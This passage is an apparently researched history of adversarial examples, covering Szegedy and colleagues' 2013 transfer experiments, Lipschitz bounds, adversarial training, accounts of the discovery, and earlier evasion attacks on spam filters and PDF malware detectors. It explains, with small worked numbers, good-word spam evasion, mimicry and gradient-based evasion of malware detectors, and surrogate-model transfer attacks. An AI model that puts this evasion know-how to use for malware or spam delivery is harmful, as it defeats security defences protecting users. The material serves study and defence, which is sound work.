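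### Do the same images fool other networks?

An attack that worked on only one network could be an accident of that network's training. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues gave the digits they had altered against each MNIST classifier to the other five. At minimal distortion, the neural networks' error rates were modest. Digits altered against the network with layers of 100 units caused 6.6 per cent errors in the network with layers of 200, while those altered against the 200-unit network caused 20.3 per cent errors in the 100-unit one. The autoencoder classifier misread under 3 per cent of each set.

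Larger perturbations caused more errors. Digits altered to fool the linear classifier with the strong penalty, at a distortion of 0.14, produced error rates of 48 and 47 per cent in the two-layer networks and 34 per cent in the autoencoder. Random noise of twice that size produced error rates of 3 to 5 per cent. The same linear classifier misclassified 21.1 per cent of the digits altered to fool the 100-unit network, but this is not evidence of transfer, because it also misclassified 21.2 per cent of the unaltered training digits.

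All six classifiers learned from the same training digits, which might explain the shared mistakes. So the researchers split MNIST's 60,000 training images in half and trained networks A and B on the first half and C on the second. A and C each had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. All three misread about 2 per cent of ordinary test digits. This time they altered the test digits, once with minimal distortion (about 0.06) and once with the same perturbations enlarged to a distortion of 0.1.

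| Change to the test digits | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, against A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Minimal, against B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Minimal, against C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Enlarged, against A | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Enlarged, against B | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Enlarged, against C | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

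Minimal perturbations transferred poorly to a network trained on different data. Network C misclassified 5.9 per cent of the digits altered to fool network A, compared with 2.4 per cent under random noise of similar size. With the enlarged perturbations, its error rate was 43 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for noise. That gap is too large to be due to chance, and since A and C had no training images in common, the two networks must have learned similar weaknesses from different digits.

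The effect of enlargement makes sense geometrically. A minimal perturbation stops just past the boundary where the attacked network changes its answer. Another network's boundary lies in a slightly different place, so the image may still be on the correct side of it, and a longer step in the same direction crosses both. (Anyone repeating the experiment should note that the paper's formula for the enlargement, 0.1 times r divided by its length, gives the stated distortion only if "length" means the root mean square. With the ordinary length, the perturbations would have shrunk to less than 0.004.)

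Shared training data made a large difference. Enlarged perturbations against B fooled A, which had different layer sizes but the same training data, 96 per cent of the time. They fooled C, which was trained on different data, only 22 per cent of the time. These results apply only to small, non-convolutional networks that classified digits. Szegedy and colleagues reported no transfer rates for AlexNet or any other network trained on photographs, so in 2013 transfer between such networks was only a reasonable guess.

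### Multiplying the layers

The paper also offers a mathematical account of how a small change could grow on its way through a network. Suppose one layer never makes the distance between two inputs more than L₁ times longer, and the next never more than L₂ times. The two together then never make it more than L₁ × L₂ times longer. The smallest such factor for a function is called its Lipschitz constant. For a network with K layers and a list of outputs φ(x), this reasoning gives

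‖φ(x) − φ(x + r)‖ ≤ L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K × ‖r‖.

If a layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where W holds the weights, its factor is at most the spectral norm of W, which is the most that W can stretch any vector. This is because the constants b cancel when we subtract the values of Wx + b for two inputs, and the function max(0, ·) never increases the difference between two numbers. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch, does not increase distances either.

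For AlexNet, Szegedy and colleagues calculated factors of 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the last three. They noted that instability could begin as early as the first layer, whose factor is above 1. The product of all eight factors is about 790,000. This product leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which rescale activations and have a separate formula in the paper.

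A guarantee based on that number would be useless. Suppose "dog" leads every other label by 10 points in the raw scores. The gap between two scores can change by at most √2 times the change in the whole list of scores, so the label cannot flip if r is shorter than 10/(√2 × 790,000), or about 0.000009. A change of that length, spread evenly over 150,528 pixel values, alters each value by less than a hundred-thousandth of one brightness level.

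The large product also doesn't prove that adversarial examples exist, as the paper points out. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a factor of 10, so the product is 100. But together they multiply both inputs by 10, so no change grows more than tenfold. The product is accurate only if the direction that each layer stretches most comes out as the direction that the next layer stretches most.

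Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, credit the 2013 paper with the first upper bound of this kind and calculate how far it can exceed the true constant. In an idealised case, where each layer stretches one direction far more than any other and these directions are unrelated between layers, every max(0, ·) step cuts the true constant by a factor of about π. AlexNet has seven such steps between its eight layers of weights, so its bound would be about 3,000 times too high. Real layers do not fit this case exactly, and Scaman and Virmaux present it as the most that their improved method could gain. They also prove that computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for a network with two layers of weights, so no known method stays fast as such networks grow.

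Zou, Balan and Singh (2018), in *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks*, also found a wide gap for the convolutional part of AlexNet. Their computed bound was about a thousand times higher than the greatest local stretching they could find numerically. With real ImageNet photographs, the ratio of output change to input change was a further thousand times below this observed maximum. These figures use squared lengths, so each gap is a factor of about 30 in ordinary lengths. The second gap is consistent with the experiments on noise, because it implies that the network responds much more weakly to typical differences between images than to a change in the worst direction.

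The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still presents the product of layer factors as a standard result, although tighter methods exist. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports bounds that almost equal the true constant for networks trained on MNIST. But Shalizi found the explanation unpersuasive because the constant is a global property of the network, and even knowing it exactly would not fully answer his objection. The constant reflects the worst pair of inputs anywhere, including inputs that look nothing like photographs, whereas the attack concerns inputs close to particular images.

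The product of the layers' factors bounds how much a perturbation can change the network's output. When this bound is small, it guarantees that no small perturbation can change the label. Szegedy and colleagues therefore suggested adding a penalty on each layer's factor during training.

### Training on the errors

Szegedy and colleagues also tried to improve a network by training it on the altered digits. Engineers already trained image classifiers on distorted copies of their images, but the researchers considered this inefficient because the distortions came from the same distribution throughout training. Adversarial examples could instead change as the network's weaknesses changed. The idea resembles hard-negative mining, an existing technique in computer vision that gives extra weight to the training examples a model gets wrong.

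The experiment used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The researchers mixed a pool of adversarial examples into the ordinary training digits and continually replaced part of the pool with new ones made against the network as it learned. The test error fell below 1.2 per cent. A network of the same size had an error of 1.6 per cent with a penalty on large weights alone, and about 1.3 per cent with carefully applied dropout. On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, the improvement over dropout is only about ten digits, too few to rank the two methods.

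Perturbing the pixels alone brought no improvement. The gain appeared only when the researchers also perturbed the activations of each layer and trained all the layers above on the results, with a separate pool of perturbed examples for every layer. Perturbing the higher layers seemed to help most. Goodfellow and colleagues later had mixed results with perturbing hidden layers. In networks whose activations have no upper limit, the activations grew so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered, and perturbing the input usually worked better. In networks with bounded activations, the two approaches did about equally well.

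In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported the trained network's accuracy on ordinary digits, but not whether it had become harder to attack. Shalizi wondered whether the training had merely moved the adversarial examples elsewhere. Gu and Rigazio saw this happen with another defence. They trained an autoencoder to turn altered digits back into the originals, and placing it in front of a classifier removed at least 90 per cent of the adversarial errors. But when they attacked the autoencoder and a convolutional classifier as one network, they needed an average distortion of only 0.038, compared with 0.095 for the classifier alone.

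Training on adversarial examples also took too much computation to be practical on a large scale, because each example needed its own L-BFGS search. Goodfellow and colleagues noted this problem when they proposed a much faster way to make adversarial examples.

### Rare, yet close to every image?

Szegedy and colleagues ended the paper by asking how a network that generalises well can fail on images that look the same as ones it gets right. They suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, yet are "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that there is one near virtually every test image. Similarly, there is a fraction between any two points on a number line, but a point chosen at random has zero probability of being a fraction. This explanation was a guess, and the researchers said they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

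At Shalizi's reading group, Martin Azizyan made the related point that a classifier could be wrong on a dense set of inputs without affecting its average error. Shalizi agreed but doubted that anyone could prove such a set exists.

The comparison with fractions cannot literally hold for these networks, because their scores vary continuously. If "ostrich" has a clear lead on an altered photograph, it keeps that lead after any small enough further change. Each such adversarial example is therefore surrounded by a small region of other adversarial examples, whereas a fraction has numbers that are not fractions arbitrarily close to it. Continuity also means that an image with a clear lead for the correct label has a small zone around it with no errors.

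A looser version, in which adversarial examples are hard to find at random but never far away, fits the measurements without requiring scattered pockets. For example, a digit might lie 1.7 from a flat boundary, with the network wrong everywhere beyond it. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 per pixel has a total length of about 1.7, but nearly all of that movement is sideways, so the digit moves only about 0.06 towards or away from the boundary. Crossing it would require a deviation 28 times larger than usual. Random sampling near the digit would practically never find an error, even if half of all possible inputs lay on the wrong side. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 moves the digit about 1 towards or away from the boundary, so it would cross in between 4 and 5 per cent of cases. The actual error under such noise was 49 per cent, so a single flat boundary is too simple a model for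 changes that large.

Later experiments suggested that adversarial examples occupy large regions rather than fine pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit step by step along a single adversarial direction and recorded the network's scores. They found that the wrong answers stayed the same over long stretches, and explicitly rejected the comparison with the rational numbers. Gu and Rigazio had expected the "blind spots" to be small enough for a little extra noise to push an altered digit back out, but this proved harder than expected. Blurring every image reduced their convolutional network's error on adversarial digits from 100 to 44 per cent, but raised its error on ordinary digits from 0.9 to 4 per cent.

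Tabacof and Valle tested the area around adversarial images more systematically. They made 125 adversarial examples for each of three classifiers, including OverFeat, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They then added random noise of varying strength to each altered image and its original, 100 times per setting, and recorded the labels. Some altered images kept their wrong labels even under noise considerably stronger than the perturbation that had created them. The wrong answers therefore occupy regions rather than isolated points, but these regions are less stable than those of right answers, since the original images withstood even more noise. The altered images also varied greatly, with some losing their wrong label after a slight disturbance and others keeping it at every noise level tried.

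## How the finding came about

Most accounts give the finding the same date as the paper. According to an article in the computer science magazine Communications of the ACM, Szegedy and his colleagues discovered in 2013 that faint changes to a photograph could make a network call a yellow school bus an ostrich. But Szegedy has said that he found such examples in 2011. If he is right, the result went unpublished for about two years, and the first examples are older than AlexNet, the network used for the ostrich pictures.

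Szegedy and colleagues did not describe in their paper how they came across the effect. What is known about its origin comes mostly from later recollections, some second- or third-hand, so the dates and motives are much less certain than the paper's measurements.

### The order of the paper

Both the abstract and the body of the paper present the result about single units before the perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues open the section on perturbations by remarking that inspecting single units had so far done little more than confirm researchers' intuitions, and then turn to methods that treat the network as a whole. Someone who knows only the paper may well assume that the researchers studied units, found nothing special about them, looked at the whole network instead and came upon its errors.

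The order of a paper is weak evidence for the order in which researchers did the work, because they usually arrange their results to make the argument easy to follow. The second half of this paper, on perturbations, doesn't use any result from the study of units in the first half. The search for perturbations needs the network's output and the input gradient, and it would work the same way whether or not the units had clear meanings.

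Both halves of the paper examine what a trained network has learned by searching for images that produce a particular response. So the same curiosity may have motivated both, even if neither experiment led to the other.

### Turning one object into another

Biggio and Roli (2017) write in *Wild Patterns*, a history of attacks on machine learning, that the researchers were trying to interpret and visualise what deep networks had learned by looking for the smallest changes to an image that would make a network mislabel it. The researchers expected to see large changes to the background, or to the structure and look of the objects, but the changes were almost invisible.

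Biggio and Roli are security researchers who had no part in the 2013 paper. They cite a talk by Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's seven authors, for this story. The talk appears to be a guest lecture he gave at Stanford in 2017. Aman Chadha (2020) published notes on that course in *What are adversarial examples?* In the notes, the story is about Szegedy alone. He had a convolutional network that classified images well and wanted to understand how it worked so that he could improve it. He took a picture of one object and followed the input gradient to raise the score of another label.

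Altering a picture until the network changed its label was a sensible way to find out which features the network used. If the network recognised airplanes by their wings and the sky around them, a picture altered to get the label "airplane" might start to show wings or a blue background. But when Szegedy tried this, the label changed and the picture looked the same as before. Chadha adds that anyone who tried it would take the result for a bug.

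This reaction makes sense, because a program that fails to update the image also leaves it looking unchanged. To rule that out, the researcher has to compare the pixel values before and after, and check that the network gives the altered image the new label.

Goodfellow's slides partly support Chadha's notes. *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), the slides for a guest lecture at Berkeley in October 2016, has a short timeline of earlier work near the start, followed by a slide headed "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'". Chadha's notes have the story about Szegedy at the same point, directly after the same list of papers, and cover many of the same later topics in a similar order. The notes are brief and sometimes garbled, but they are probably a fair record of what Goodfellow told his students.

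However, the notes and *Wild Patterns* don't confirm each other, because both depend on Goodfellow. He could easily have heard the story from Szegedy, since they wrote two papers together. But the 2013 paper lists him at the University of Montreal, while Szegedy was at Google, and nothing in these accounts shows that he was present when Szegedy first saw the effect. His account is most likely second-hand, which would make Biggio and Roli's third-hand.

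The paper's method gives this account some independent support, because it suits people studying networks better than people planning to attack them. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label, which is a good way to measure how sensitive a network is. But as Biggio and Roli point out, someone who wants to evade a classifier would rather make it as confident as possible in the wrong answer, within whatever limit applies to the changes.

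### Two years in a drawer

Szegedy gave his own account in an interview with Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI. Scale AI published highlights as *Christian Szegedy* and lists the episode in its podcast, *AI Futures*, but dates neither. The introduction credits Szegedy with inventing batch normalisation, which he and a colleague published in 2015, so he was recalling events at least several years old.

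Wang asked Szegedy about the title of the 2013 paper, which presents the perturbations as a curiosity. Szegedy called the answer "a stupid story". He said that he had discovered the examples in 2011 and set them aside for "more than a year, or almost two years". He and his manager had planned a paper on them alone, with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", a year before the joint paper, but he said he was too lazy to write it.

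Then Wojciech Zaremba, who became the paper's second author, came to Szegedy with the idea of a joint paper on several intriguing properties of neural networks. Szegedy would contribute his examples and other people would add their own material. Some of them dropped out, for reasons such as not finding their material interesting enough, and the paper ended up being mostly about adversarial examples. Szegedy said that if he had known this beforehand, he would have written it with Zaremba alone, or perhaps by himself, and called it "Adversarial Examples".

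Szegedy's account is the only first-hand one of the three, and parts of it are easy to believe, since people seldom make up stories about their own laziness. It also explains why the paper has an oddly broad title and two loosely connected halves. But Szegedy had a reason to prefer an early date, because 2011 would put him ahead of other researchers who published similar attacks in 2013. He may also have misremembered the year.

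Szegedy and colleagues titled the paper's section on perturbations "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", almost exactly the title Szegedy recalled for the planned article. The phrase was therefore in use by December 2013, years before the interview. This is consistent with Szegedy's account of a separate paper planned in 2012 but doesn't prove it, because he could have remembered the heading and attached it to the earlier plan.

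Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* supports the claim of a long delay but gives a different reason for it. According to the article, the Google team published its first paper in 2014, two years after discovering that the attack might be possible, because it wanted to make sure the effect was real and not an anomaly. Szegedy's explanation is that he did not get round to writing it up. These explanations could both be true, since a person can put off writing and also doubt a strange result. Szegedy's deserves somewhat more weight because it is less flattering and comes from the person who made the decision.

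### Which network could it have been?

The date of the discovery is uncertain. If Szegedy found the examples in 2011, two to three years passed before the paper came out in December 2013, which is longer than the "almost two years" he mentioned. The figures agree if that period ended when Zaremba approached him, some months before the paper came out, or if Szegedy found the examples in early 2012 and was slightly wrong about the year. Popular Science's dates, taken literally, also give 2012, but the magazine counts back from 2014, when the paper was already public.

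AlexNet dates from 2012, so a finding from 2011 must have involved some other network. Szegedy could have had access to one, since he joined Google as a software engineer in 2010, according to DeepAI's *Christian Szegedy*. One network in the 2013 paper, QuocNet, already existed by 2011. It was trained on YouTube images and comes from a preprint of that year whose authors included several Google researchers.

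Szegedy and colleagues used QuocNet only for the perturbations, not for the published unit study. Its altered car images may be left over from the first experiments, but the team could just as well have made them in 2013 with a network that Google already had. The first experiments may instead have used small networks for handwritten digits, or the convolutional networks that researchers had built long before AlexNet.

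Chadha's notes fit the early date less well. They place the story in 2013 and describe the network as one that could "classify images very well", which sounds more like AlexNet or one of its successors. Perhaps Goodfellow gave the year of publication, as most people do, and described the network as his audience would imagine it. Or Szegedy may have first seen the effect late in 2012, after AlexNet. He would then have kept the examples in the drawer for little more than a year, and both his "2011" and his "almost two years" would be wrong. The earlier date is more likely, because it requires only one loose description in a student's notes, while the later date requires Szegedy to have misremembered twice.

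### How well the accounts fit together

Goodfellow's and Szegedy's accounts are compatible. Goodfellow explains what Szegedy was trying to do and why the result surprised him. Szegedy explains when it happened and how it reached print, but in the published highlights he does not mention what he was looking for. If both are right, Szegedy tried in 2011 to see what a network had learned by pushing images towards other labels, found that the images hardly changed, and put the result aside. The "they" in *Wild Patterns* would then refer loosely to Szegedy alone, a common simplification when a paper has seven authors.

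Szegedy's account is much harder to reconcile with the idea that the unit study produced the finding. If he had the examples in 2011, they came before any of the experiments on AlexNet's units, which make up half of the published unit study. They also came before the joint paper, for which he says other people were to supply material. He describes that material only as "other stuff", so the unit study may have begun earlier, and someone may have compared units with random directions in a digit network in 2011 or before. But nobody involved has claimed that such a comparison led to the perturbations. The only support for that idea is the order of topics in the paper, which Szegedy's account explains in another way.

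Much of this is unconfirmed. Szegedy is the only source for the year 2011. No account identifies the network he was using or the first image he altered, and none includes the recollections of Zaremba, of the manager who helped plan the earlier paper, or of the colleagues who dropped out. The accounts also leave unclear who first thought to test whether one network's adversarial examples would fool another. A dated draft of the "Blind Spots" paper, or an old e-mail with a few altered images attached, would settle the most important question, which is when the finding was made.

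### Was it serendipity?

People often call a discovery like this one serendipitous, meaning roughly that someone found something valuable without looking for it. Ohid Yaqub, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, divided serendipity into four types in *Serendipity* (2018), based on whether the researcher was searching for something in particular and how the discovery related to a problem that needed solving. He named the types after the writer Horace Walpole, who coined the word "serendipity" in 1754, the sociologist Robert Merton, the American science administrator Vannevar Bush and the economist Paula Stephan.

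| Type | The search | The discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Walpolian | Aimed at a particular problem | Solves a different problem |
| Mertonian | Aimed at a particular problem | Solves that problem by an unexpected route |
| Bushian | No particular aim | Solves a problem that already exists |
| Stephanian | No particular aim | Solves a problem that comes up later |

Adversarial examples fit the scheme only roughly, because their discovery revealed a problem rather than solving one. If an answer to a question also counts as a solution, the scheme still helps show what the different accounts imply.

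If the unit study led to the perturbations, the discovery was a case of Walpolian serendipity, because the researchers were asking whether single units carry meaning and found out something about the stability of the whole network. The paper can also be read as involving no serendipity. Szegedy and colleagues describe the assumption that networks are stable near their training images, and then show that it fails. If they set out to test that assumption, the result was a surprising answer to a planned question.

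By Goodfellow's account, the case is also Walpolian, since Szegedy wanted to know which visible features the network had learned and found an unexpected weakness. It could instead be called Mertonian, because a perturbation that changes the network's answer from "car" to "not a car" does reveal something about how the network tells the two apart, which is what Szegedy wanted to know. But in 2013 Szegedy and his coauthors treated the examples as blind spots, not as evidence of what the network had learned, so the Walpolian label better describes how they understood their result.

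The type depends on what Szegedy was doing in 2011, which his interview does not settle. If he was only playing with a network to see what would happen, the finding would be Stephanian, because its main uses came later. The two-year wait before publication does not show whether his original search had an aim. Together, Szegedy's and Goodfellow's accounts point to the Walpolian type, but this classification is only as reliable as Goodfellow's second-hand report of the motive.

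### The decisions that followed

Chance played only a small part in the discovery. Szegedy did not plan for the picture to look the same when its label changed. Everything after that was deliberate, beginning with the decision not to dismiss the result as a programming error.

The checks with other networks, random noise and separate training data were also deliberate. At least one dates from 2012 or later, because AlexNet did not exist before then. The accounts do not show how many of the others Szegedy had done before Zaremba's proposal. If most date from 2013, the joint paper not only published an older result but also provided the evidence that made it convincing.

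Szegedy needed other people's help to publish the finding, though he had not needed it to make the first observation. He had the examples, a working title and a manager willing to write the paper with him, but no paper appeared. By his own account, it took a colleague with a different plan to get the result published, and that plan only partly succeeded.

The delay may have helped the paper's reception. In 2011, a network that mislabelled photographs would have surprised few people. By the end of 2013, many more researchers were using deep networks and had begun to trust them, and the team could demonstrate the effect on the best-known network. But by waiting, Szegedy also lost a clear claim to have been first in print, because a group of security researchers that included Biggio and Roli published a gradient-based attack on neural networks that same year. They had developed it for quite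 different reasons.

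## Earlier attacks on classifiers and how far they anticipated the finding

Security researchers had been attacking classifiers for almost ten years when Szegedy and his colleagues published their 2013 paper. They worked mainly on spam filters and malware detectors, which spammers and malware writers have an obvious reason to evade. By September 2013 they had a gradient attack on neural networks, a systematic way of describing attackers and several ideas for defences. Much of the method in the second half of the paper therefore had precedents. But the security researchers had not shown its most surprising result, that a leading image classifier could fail on an ordinary photograph after a change that hardly anyone would notice.

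### Getting past a spam filter

An evasion attack changes an input so that an already trained classifier misclassifies it. Tampering with the training data is a separate kind of attack, called poisoning. In security terms, making an adversarial example is an evasion attack, although the two expressions come from different fields.

Spam filtering supplied the standard case. A linear filter gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2 and a message contains "cheap" (1.5), "pills" (2.5) and "click" (1.0). Its total is 5.0, so the filter blocks it. Words that are common in honest e-mail have negative weights, and the spammer adds some of them at the end:

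| Word added | Weight | New total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "meeting" | −1.2 | 3.8 | Blocked |
| "attached" | −0.9 | 2.9 | Blocked |
| "regards" | −0.7 | 2.2 | Blocked |
| "Tuesday" | −0.5 | 1.7 | Delivered |

The recipient still gets an advertisement for cheap pills, followed by four stray words. A spammer can also disguise the bad words. Writing "pi11s" lowers the original total by 2.5, and adding "meeting" then brings it down to 1.3, so two changes are enough. Biggio and Roli describe both tricks in *Wild Patterns*, where the spammer keeps the message readable by changing the words with the largest weights first. For a linear filter, the weights are the input gradient and are the same for every message, so good words that get one advertisement through will also help the next one.

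### Games, queries and a catalogue of attacks

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between the classifier and its adversary, the spammer. Their method works out the adversary's best strategy and then produces the classifier that does best against it. In the example above, the filter's owner can foresee that a seller of pills will add "meeting" and "attached", and can give those words less weight in a message that also mentions pills. In their tests on spam, this approach could greatly outperform a filter trained in the usual way. The same reasoning applies to fraud. A later paper with the same main title, *Adversarial classification* (2018), points out that a fraudster who learns that one huge transaction attracts attention can switch to frequent small ones.

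Biggio and Roli consider the 2004 method of Dalvi and colleagues an early relative of adversarial training, because it retrains the classifier on simulated attacks. Both methods use attacks to improve the classifier, but Dalvi and colleagues were preparing for an opponent they knew existed, whereas Szegedy and colleagues added altered digits to the training set mainly to lower the error on ordinary ones.

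The game assumed that the spammer knew the filter perfectly. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called this unrealistic and asked how much an attacker could learn by sending messages and seeing which ones got through. Suppose a spammer's message totals 2.2, just above the threshold. If adding "Tuesday" gets it delivered, that word must have a weight of −0.2 or lower. By repeating the test with other words, the spammer can build a list of good words without seeing the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek gave efficient algorithms for reverse engineering linear classifiers and tried them on spam filtering.

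They also put a price on the attack. Their linear cost function is

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the message the spammer would like to send, x is the message that actually goes out, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The attacker wants an x that the filter accepts at a low cost. If the features are pixels and all the costs are equal, this is close to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed eight years later, when they looked for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. Lowd and Meek add up absolute changes instead of squared ones, and their attacker cannot see the weights, but both searches start from a given input and try to stay near it.

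In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the theory to classifiers that divide all possible inputs into two sets, one of which is convex, meaning that it has no dents or holes. They showed that an attacker can evade these classifiers with close to the smallest possible change to an input, without first mapping the boundary between the sets. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. They also considered a wider family of ways to measure the change, including the Euclidean distance that Szegedy and colleagues later minimised. By 2010, researchers had therefore stated and partly solved the problem of finding the nearest misclassified input, but they had not applied this work to photographs or to deep networks, whose regions need not be convex.

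Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on machine learning into types in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006). In Biggio and Roli's account of the scheme that grew out of this work, a causative attack influences the training data, while an exploratory one only affects inputs at the time of use. An integrity attack gets something harmful past the system, while an availability attack makes the system useless to its legitimate users. An attack can also be targeted at particular inputs or indiscriminate. The good-word attack is exploratory and violates integrity, and so is an attack that makes AlexNet label a photograph of a bus as an ostrich. The scheme covered adversarial examples seven years before the term existed, but it did not predict how small a successful change could be.

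Globerson and Roweis proposed a defence in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006). They trained classifiers to keep the loss low even if an opponent deleted the most useful features of each input, up to a fixed number. This favours spreading the weight over many features. Suppose one message scores 5 because of a single word with a weight of 5, and another scores 5 because of five words with a weight of 1 each. Deleting the best word reduces the first score to 0 but the second only to 4. Globerson and Roweis tested their method on handwritten digits as well as spam, so at least one defence against hostile changes had dealt with images by 2006, although deleting a pixel is a much cruder change than shifting it by a few grey levels.

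### A detector that seemed immune

All these attacks worked best against linear classifiers, and some researchers hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. The best evidence for this hope came from Šrndić and Laskov's *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (presented in February 2013). A PDF file consists of nested objects, and their detector looked only at which structural elements a file contained. In their main comparison, it caught 99.88 per cent of malicious files and raised false alarms on about 0.01 per cent of harmless ones.

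Šrndić and Laskov then tried to defeat their own detector. They assumed the attacker knows the model completely but can only add material to a file, because removing something might break the malicious code. A decision tree, which classifies a file by a series of yes-or-no tests, was so easy to evade that they advised against using one for any security purpose. The attacker only has to find a test where an added element leads to the result "harmless".

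A linear support vector machine (SVM) was only slightly harder to evade. An SVM places the boundary between two classes so that the nearest training examples lie as far from it as possible. The attacker finds the element with the most negative weight and adds copies of it to the file. If the file's score is 3 and that weight is −0.4, eight copies lower the score to −0.2, and the file passes.

That trick failed against an SVM with an RBF kernel. This nonlinear version compares a new file x with stored training files xᵢ, using the similarity exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which drops towards zero as the files become less alike. The score is a weighted sum of these similarities, so no single element always counts in the file's favour. Šrndić and Laskov therefore used mimicry. They took the harmless test file that the SVM classified most confidently and copied all its features into 5,000 malicious files.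 The number of missed files rose from 28 to 30. They give the increase as 0.025 per cent, although 2 in 5,000 is 0.04 per cent. The same attack was highly effective against the linear version, but their accounts of how effective differ. In one place they report that accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, and in another that the attack succeeded half the time. With equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, an accuracy of 50 per cent would mean that nearly every malicious file got through.

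They attributed the robustness to nonlinearity. They thought the features that the RBF version really used lay behind a complicated transformation that an attacker could not easily reverse, but acknowledged that they had no rigorous explanation. They also proposed that a classifier's robustness trades off against its explainability, since the decision tree was the easiest of the three both to understand and to fool.

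The experiment gives only weak support to this view, because the attack was not designed with the RBF version's workings in mind. Geometry may explain part of the result. A disguised file contains everything in the harmless file plus its own malicious elements. If it has 50 elements that the harmless file lacks, the squared distance between the two is 50, and with γ = 0.1 their similarity is exp(−5), or about 0.007. By this measure, the disguised file is barely similar to the file it imitates, so copying more harmless material does little to help it evade detection.

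Another result in the same paper suggested that the detector was less secure than it seemed. In one week of a ten-week trial on newly submitted files, it missed 37 per cent of the malicious ones. Nearly all the files it missed were 1,842 files with identical structure, probably automatically generated variants. No one seems to have designed them to beat this particular detector. They lay very close to the boundary, on the wrong side, and the detector caught a second group of files that had the same structure plus eleven further elements.

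### The gradient attack of September 2013

Biggio and Roli recall that the paper made them wonder what would happen if an attack were designed specifically for a nonlinear classifier. The gradient of the classifier's score gives the direction in which the score changes fastest, so the attacker doesn't need to reverse the whole transformation. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) presented such an attack in Prague that September, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*. Two of the eight authors were Šrndić and Laskov, who helped overturn their own conclusion within seven months.

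Let g(x) be the classifier's score, positive for malicious inputs and negative for harmless ones. Starting from a malicious input x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where d measures the size of the change and d_max is the most that the attacker can afford. The search repeats three steps until the score stops falling:

1. Compute the gradient of g at the current input.
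2. Move a small step in the direction that lowers g.
3. If the input is now further than d_max from x⁰, bring it back to the limit.

Biggio and colleagues did the reverse of Szegedy and colleagues, who fixed the wrong label and minimised the change. They explicitly rejected stopping just past the boundary, because a defender could defeat such attacks by moving the threshold slightly. They mentioned L-BFGS, which Szegedy and colleagues used, as one possible method, but chose plain gradient descent.

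They also noticed that the search could wander into regions with no training data, where the score is unreliable, and get stuck there. So they added a mimicry term that rewards similarity to known harmless examples:

minimise g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum covers n harmless examples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x is close to xᵢ, and h determines how quickly k falls with distance. λ determines how much the term counts. With λ = 0, the attack uses only the classifier's score.

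For the main experiment, they used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, half for training and half for testing, and averaged the results over five random splits. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that mark different types of object in a PDF file. The attacker could raise a count but not lower it. They set each classifier's threshold so that it raised false alarms on 0.5 per cent of harmless files, then measured how many malicious files it missed.

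Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear SVM. For most files, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reached the maximum count of 100, then moved on to the next. The SVM with an RBF kernel took more keywords to evade, but the attack worked on it too. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a later survey of attacks on PDF detectors, counts this as the first evidence that an attacker can evade nonlinear malware detectors.

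Neural networks with one hidden layer at first seemed much more robust, because the search hardly moves when the gradient is almost zero. The final step of these networks turns a total h into a score g = 1/(1 + e⁻ʰ) between 0 and 1, with the threshold between those values instead of at zero. Every entry of the input gradient contains the factor g(1 − g), which is 0.25 at g = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at g = 0.999. The gradient is therefore almost zero for a malicious file with a score close to 1. The attacks on the networks became highly successful with the mimicry term, which supplies a direction of its own.

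Szegedy and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they minimised a loss for the wrong label. With the cross-entropy loss for "harmless", −ln(1 − g), the factor is g instead of g(1 − g), which makes it about a thousand times larger at g = 0.999. The networks had appeared robust because the attack with the smaller factor was weak.

Biggio and colleagues also tested an attacker who could not see the target classifier. They labelled 100 files from the test set with the target's answers and used them to train a surrogate, a second classifier of the same type that imitated the target. Then they attacked the surrogate and gave the altered files to the target. Without mimicry, this worked almost as well as attacking the target directly. Results were similar when they used true labels instead of the target's answers. Since the surrogate and the target had learned from different files, the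 attack transferred between separate training sets. This result was published three months before the paper by Szegedy and colleagues.

### A three that counts as a seven

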